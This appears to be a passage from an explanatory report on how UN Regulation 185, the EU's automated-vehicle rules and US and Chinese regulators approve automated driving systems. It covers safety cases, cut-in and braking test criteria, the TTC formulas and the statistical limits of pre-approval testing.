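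A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the treaty's members six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will enter into force around 30 January 2027. An official of the UN working party on automated vehicles also told the news agency AFP that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, while UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected this about a month after the vote. The global regulation has no common starting date for manufacturers, because it binds them only through national law.

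### What the UN rules require

An automated driving system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver and must not pose an unreasonable risk. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, notes that the draft global regulation covers nominal, critical and failure situations. Nominal situations are ordinary traffic, critical ones call for emergency action, and in failure situations part of the vehicle or its driving system has stopped working. For example, a cut-in is nominal if a van moves in 60 metres ahead and the car only has to slow gently, critical if the van moves in 15 metres ahead in heavy rain, and a failure situation if the car's front radar stops working as the van moves over.

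GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary from a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists four things that the manufacturer has to provide:

- a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life;
- tests in simulators, on tracks and on real roads;
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use;
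- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles go into service.

The authority reviews these documents and can run its own confirmatory tests. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the assessor chooses scenarios to suit the system, its operating conditions and the claims in its safety case. The tests can take place in a simulator and can go beyond the declared conditions. For example, if a manufacturer claims its car handles cut-ins in light rain, an assessor could also test one in heavy rain to see whether the car detects that it has reached its limits.

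The guidance also deals with how to judge whether the tests cover enough. The European Commission proposed measuring their coverage of four things: the operating environment, the system's driving skills, the scenario types and the traffic rules. According to a footnote in the proposal, none of the four measures is enough by itself. A table with a result for every scenario type would therefore be only part of the evidence.

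The guidance is less exact about how many tests are enough. For tests of how a system falls back to a safer state, another Commission proposal encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and the total number. It also removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. Without such methods, a short run of successes can look more convincing than it is. For example, twenty tests without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

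Simulations have to meet separate credibility requirements. A June 2026 proposal to amend the global text, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. In the Toyota tests described earlier, the simulation matched the track results for cut-outs but not for cut-ins, so the scope and limitations have to be documented by scenario type.

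Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must notify regulators of critical events and send periodic reports on wider trends. Consumer Reports wants US reporting rules to require mileage as well. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objects to the draft's reporting thresholds. One threshold is whether a vehicle had to be towed, and the alliance points out that minor sensor damage can leave an automated car undrivable. Jang's study of US crashes supports the objection, because counting towed driverless cars reversed the result for sideswipes.

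### The dispute over pass marks

In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN forum that the drafts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs reproduces the record of this statement in *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft sets no single performance threshold.

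One reason for this choice is that automated vehicles do very different jobs. A slow shuttle on a university campus and a lorry on a motorway need different tests, and a list that suited both would be either very long or very general. Developers could also tune their systems to a published list, as they can with simulator benchmarks. Another reason is that a test passed before a change to the software or the operating area cannot show that the manufacturer's safety claims still hold afterwards. Consumer Reports supports the requirement for both a management system and a safety case because manufacturers have to show this.

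The main objection is that the threshold for approval is unclear. The alliance supports the global regulation overall but argues that "competent and careful" has no measurable baseline and that the validation rules set no point at which testing is complete. It wants objective performance measures and acceptance criteria for individual scenarios. Consumer Reports also wants objective criteria for comparing a system with a human driver.

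The two organisations disagree about who should check the evidence. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a manufacturer's unreviewed statement about its own product. The alliance defends the US system, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess these systems across the full range of complex traffic. If the alliance is right, independent reviewers will need more expertise as well as legal authority.

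Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a manufacturer should explain how it defines the human standard, a competent and careful driver, but no single approach counts as better than the others. In the earlier example of a van that starts to cut in 17 metres ahead, one reference driver from UN Regulation 157 hits the van and the other avoids it, so two manufacturers could both follow the guidance and disagree about whether that crash was preventable.

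The rules also require, without exception, that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The alliance considers this unachievable because of hidden objects, unpredictable road users and the physics of braking. The wording covers only collisions that the system causes, and a car that another driver hits from behind has not necessarily caused the collision. Deciding whether a system complies therefore requires an analysis of causes. A proposal for the guidance would require manufacturers to carry out this analysis for any collision involving the system during their real-world tests or the confirmatory tests, and to show that they had dealt with any contribution the system made.

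Regulators are still working on these gaps. In September 2026, the UK listed inconsistencies in Regulation 185, including requirements that have no specific provision for assessing them (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Regulators may adopt the guidance document explaining Regulation 185 in March 2027, about two months after the regulation should enter into force, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

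### The European Union's scenario catalogue

The European Union already has rules for approving fully automated vehicles, and they specify more numerical values. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that operate in a set area or on a set route, as well as automated valet parking. It sets out a minimum set of traffic scenarios that manufacturers must use where relevant to the vehicle's operating conditions. This set covers the main scenario types very unevenly.

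| Scenario type | What the vehicle has to do | Numbers in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Merging when turning into a road | Leave enough time for traffic that has priority | Minimum TTC, assuming the other driver reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at up to 3 m/s² |
| Merging onto a motorway | Match the speed of traffic, signal and enter safely | Those for lane changes in UN Regulation 157 |
| Cut-in | Avoid a collision if the TTC is above a limit | A formula for the limit |
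| Sudden braking | Avoid a collision even if the vehicle ahead brakes fully | None for the following distance |
| Cut-out | Accelerate, slow down or stop | None |
| Congestion | Detect it and respond appropriately | None |

For cut-ins, the vehicle must avoid a collision if:

TTC > v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the hardest braking the rule assumes, ρ is the delay before braking starts and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For most vehicles, β is 6 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. If passengers are standing or have no seat belts, β falls to 2.4, because harder braking could throw them over, and τ falls to 0.12 seconds. The table compares the resulting limits with those in UN Regulation 157.

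| Difference in speed | EU, most vehicles | EU, standing or unbelted passengers | UN Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 0.74 s | 0.58 s |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 1.90 s | 1.04 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s | 1.74 s |

The EU limit for most vehicles is 0.1 seconds lower than the UN limit at every speed, which makes it stricter because the vehicle has to cope with closer cut-ins. The TTC measurement point, 30 centimetres into the lane, and the visibility condition are the same as in the UN rule.

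The limits also differ greatly between vehicles. Suppose the van in the earlier example starts moving into the lane 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, travelling 8 metres per second slower. When it is 30 centimetres into the lane, the TTC is 1.1 seconds. An automated car must avoid the collision because the TTC is above its limit of 0.92 seconds, but a shuttle with standing passengers doesn't have to, because its limit is 1.83 seconds. Two vehicles could therefore pass every required cut-in test even if one faced much easier cut-ins than the other.

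The rule for sudden braking, by contrast, has no TTC limit. The vehicle must avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has just cut in. In effect, this controls the following distance. The ego vehicle needs a gap of about 10 metres if both vehicles travel at 50 km/h, the leader brakes at 9.8 metres per second squared and the ego vehicle brakes with the values given above for most vehicles. A manufacturer can make the test easier by having its vehicle follow from further back.

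The EU and UN texts on merging differ in emphasis. The EU catalogue states that traffic with priority should not have to slow down when an automated vehicle turns into its lane, and then sets a minimum time to collision (TTC). A driver who closes in at 10 metres per second, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs a TTC of 3.2 seconds, or a gap of 32 metres, to match the vehicle's speed without hitting it. A UK proposal for the UN guidance treats joining from a slip road as normal interaction, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. An automated vehicle that never made other drivers slow down might be unable to join a busy motorway.

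Manufacturers must create scenarios beyond those in the catalogue, using traffic data and expert analysis, to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations. They should not limit speeds, gaps and other quantities to values already found in databases, which partly addresses the shortage of extreme events in recorded traffic. They may also depart from the catalogue's own numbers if they document their reasons and the vehicle's performance in service supports them.

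*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, March 2026) added detailed tests for automated valet parking. In one, testers take the smallest road user that the system can detect and place it in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or just after the top of a ramp. The vehicle must stop, then continue once the path is clear. Another test checks whether the vehicle gives way to one that reaches a merging area at about the same time. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

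A parking system must also avoid colliding with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. This rule is much stricter than the one for cut-ins on the road, but speeds are lower. A car that brakes with the values above stops within about 8 metres from the maximum speed of 30 km/h. The manufacturer has to choose a lower speed where people could step out closer than that.

### What approval leaves to the road

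A footnote in the 2022 regulation suggests an overall target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, though manufacturers can use another measure. No test programme can confirm such a low rate directly. Even if nobody died, it would take about 30 million hours of driving to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below the target. EU rules limit most fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles that each drove ten hours a day would take about five and a half years to drive 30 million hours.

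Approval therefore rests on an argument that the system is safe enough to enter service. The authority audits the manufacturer's management system, assesses its safety concept and checks the evidence with selected tests. If it is satisfied, it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

Eriksson (2026) criticises this arrangement in *A Laboratory on the Road*, arguing that the EU process never resolves the uncertainties before approval and instead adjusts both the technology and the rules once vehicles are on the market. In his view, this makes public roads an extension of the laboratory and road users the subjects of an experiment.

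The calculation above supports his factual point, since some of the uncertainty can only shrink through use. That doesn't mean the vehicles are more dangerous than the human-driven ones they replace, and a rule that demanded proof in advance would keep even the safest system off the road. The practical questions are how many people bear the risk while the evidence is weak, and how quickly someone notices a problem. The cap on registrations limits how many people are exposed. The Commission has started to lift it, beginning with valet parking, where speeds are low.

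Warning signs that appear before crashes could make monitoring faster. In October 2026, the Commission presented a study of such indicators to the UN drafting group, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large US study of everyday driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision. Because these figures are pooled, they do not show whether either indicator works as well for cut-ins as for sudden braking. The data recorder required by the EU stores the start of every emergency manoeuvre, with the reason where appropriate, so a manufacturer could count emergencies by scenario type and compare them with its test results.

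### China and the United States

China's mandatory standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the national regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions. These could make manufacturers' results easier to compare if they fix the speeds, gaps and pass marks of the tests.

US law requires federal safety standards to be objective and measurable. The UN approach fits this requirement poorly because a safety case depends on judgement. The alliance suggests separating the requirements that could become safety standards from those, such as documentation and reporting, that belong in other regulations.

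NHTSA asked for comments on the draft global regulation in January 2026. It has also completed research on how 81 existing safety standards could apply to new vehicle designs, and says the results will inform its work on modernising those standards. That work addresses obstacles that existing rules create for automated vehicles, not how well the vehicles respond to a cut-in.

On 31 July 2026, the agency also began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with comments open until 31 July 2027. The proposed topics include safety cases, driving skills and testing methods, along with two specific traffic situations, roadworks and interactions with emergency responders. No proposed chapter title mentions merging, cut-ins, sudden braking or congestion, although the chapter on driving skills could include them. Because the guidance is voluntary, passing any scenario tests it names would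 not be a condition of sale.

### The whole vehicle, not the predictor

The EU catalogue sets requirements for the vehicle's behaviour but not for the accuracy of its forecasts. The UN rules likewise describe the behaviour of the complete system. The alliance complains that these rules lack quantitative measures even for the system's driving skills, so they leave manufacturers to decide whether and how to score prediction. Eriksson identifies this focus on overall behaviour, rather than on how individual components work, as one of the main changes in EU regulation.

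The closest thing to a prediction requirement is a clause in the EU regulation requiring the system to show anticipatory behaviour, for instance when another vehicle cuts in. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) welcomed this requirement in its comments on a draft EU act but objected that the draft included no explicit assessment of it.

Passing the cut-in test is not evidence of good prediction, because a car that makes no forecast can also pass. When the van starts to change lanes 40 metres ahead, the TTC is still 3.6 seconds once the van is 30 centimetres into the lane, well above the 0.92-second limit for a car. A car that braked only at that point would have ample time to avoid a collision. A car with an excellent predictor could also fail because its planner did not use the forecast or its brakes responded late.

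A manufacturer can still include prediction results in its evidence. On the EU application form, the manufacturer reports the methods, results and uncertainty of its validation, so it could include a table of prediction scores by scenario type, with confidence intervals. The table could support a claim that the car recognises cut-ins early, but the manufacturer would also have to show that the complete vehicle responds safely.

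Regulators are also considering whether a supplier could get a driving system approved separately, before a carmaker installs it. The UK and its vehicle approval agency told the UN group in October 2026 that this could avoid repeated assessments, but that dividing the requirements would be difficult. Under their proposal, the system would still be validated in vehicles, and its predictor would not be approved separately from the rest of the system.

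Testing prediction separately is even harder with end-to-end systems, because some produce no forecast to score. At the same meeting, Japan raised concerns that regulators can see little of how such a model makes decisions, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. It proposed that the group first identify the main problems, then discuss whether these systems need separate requirements, and only then amend the rules.
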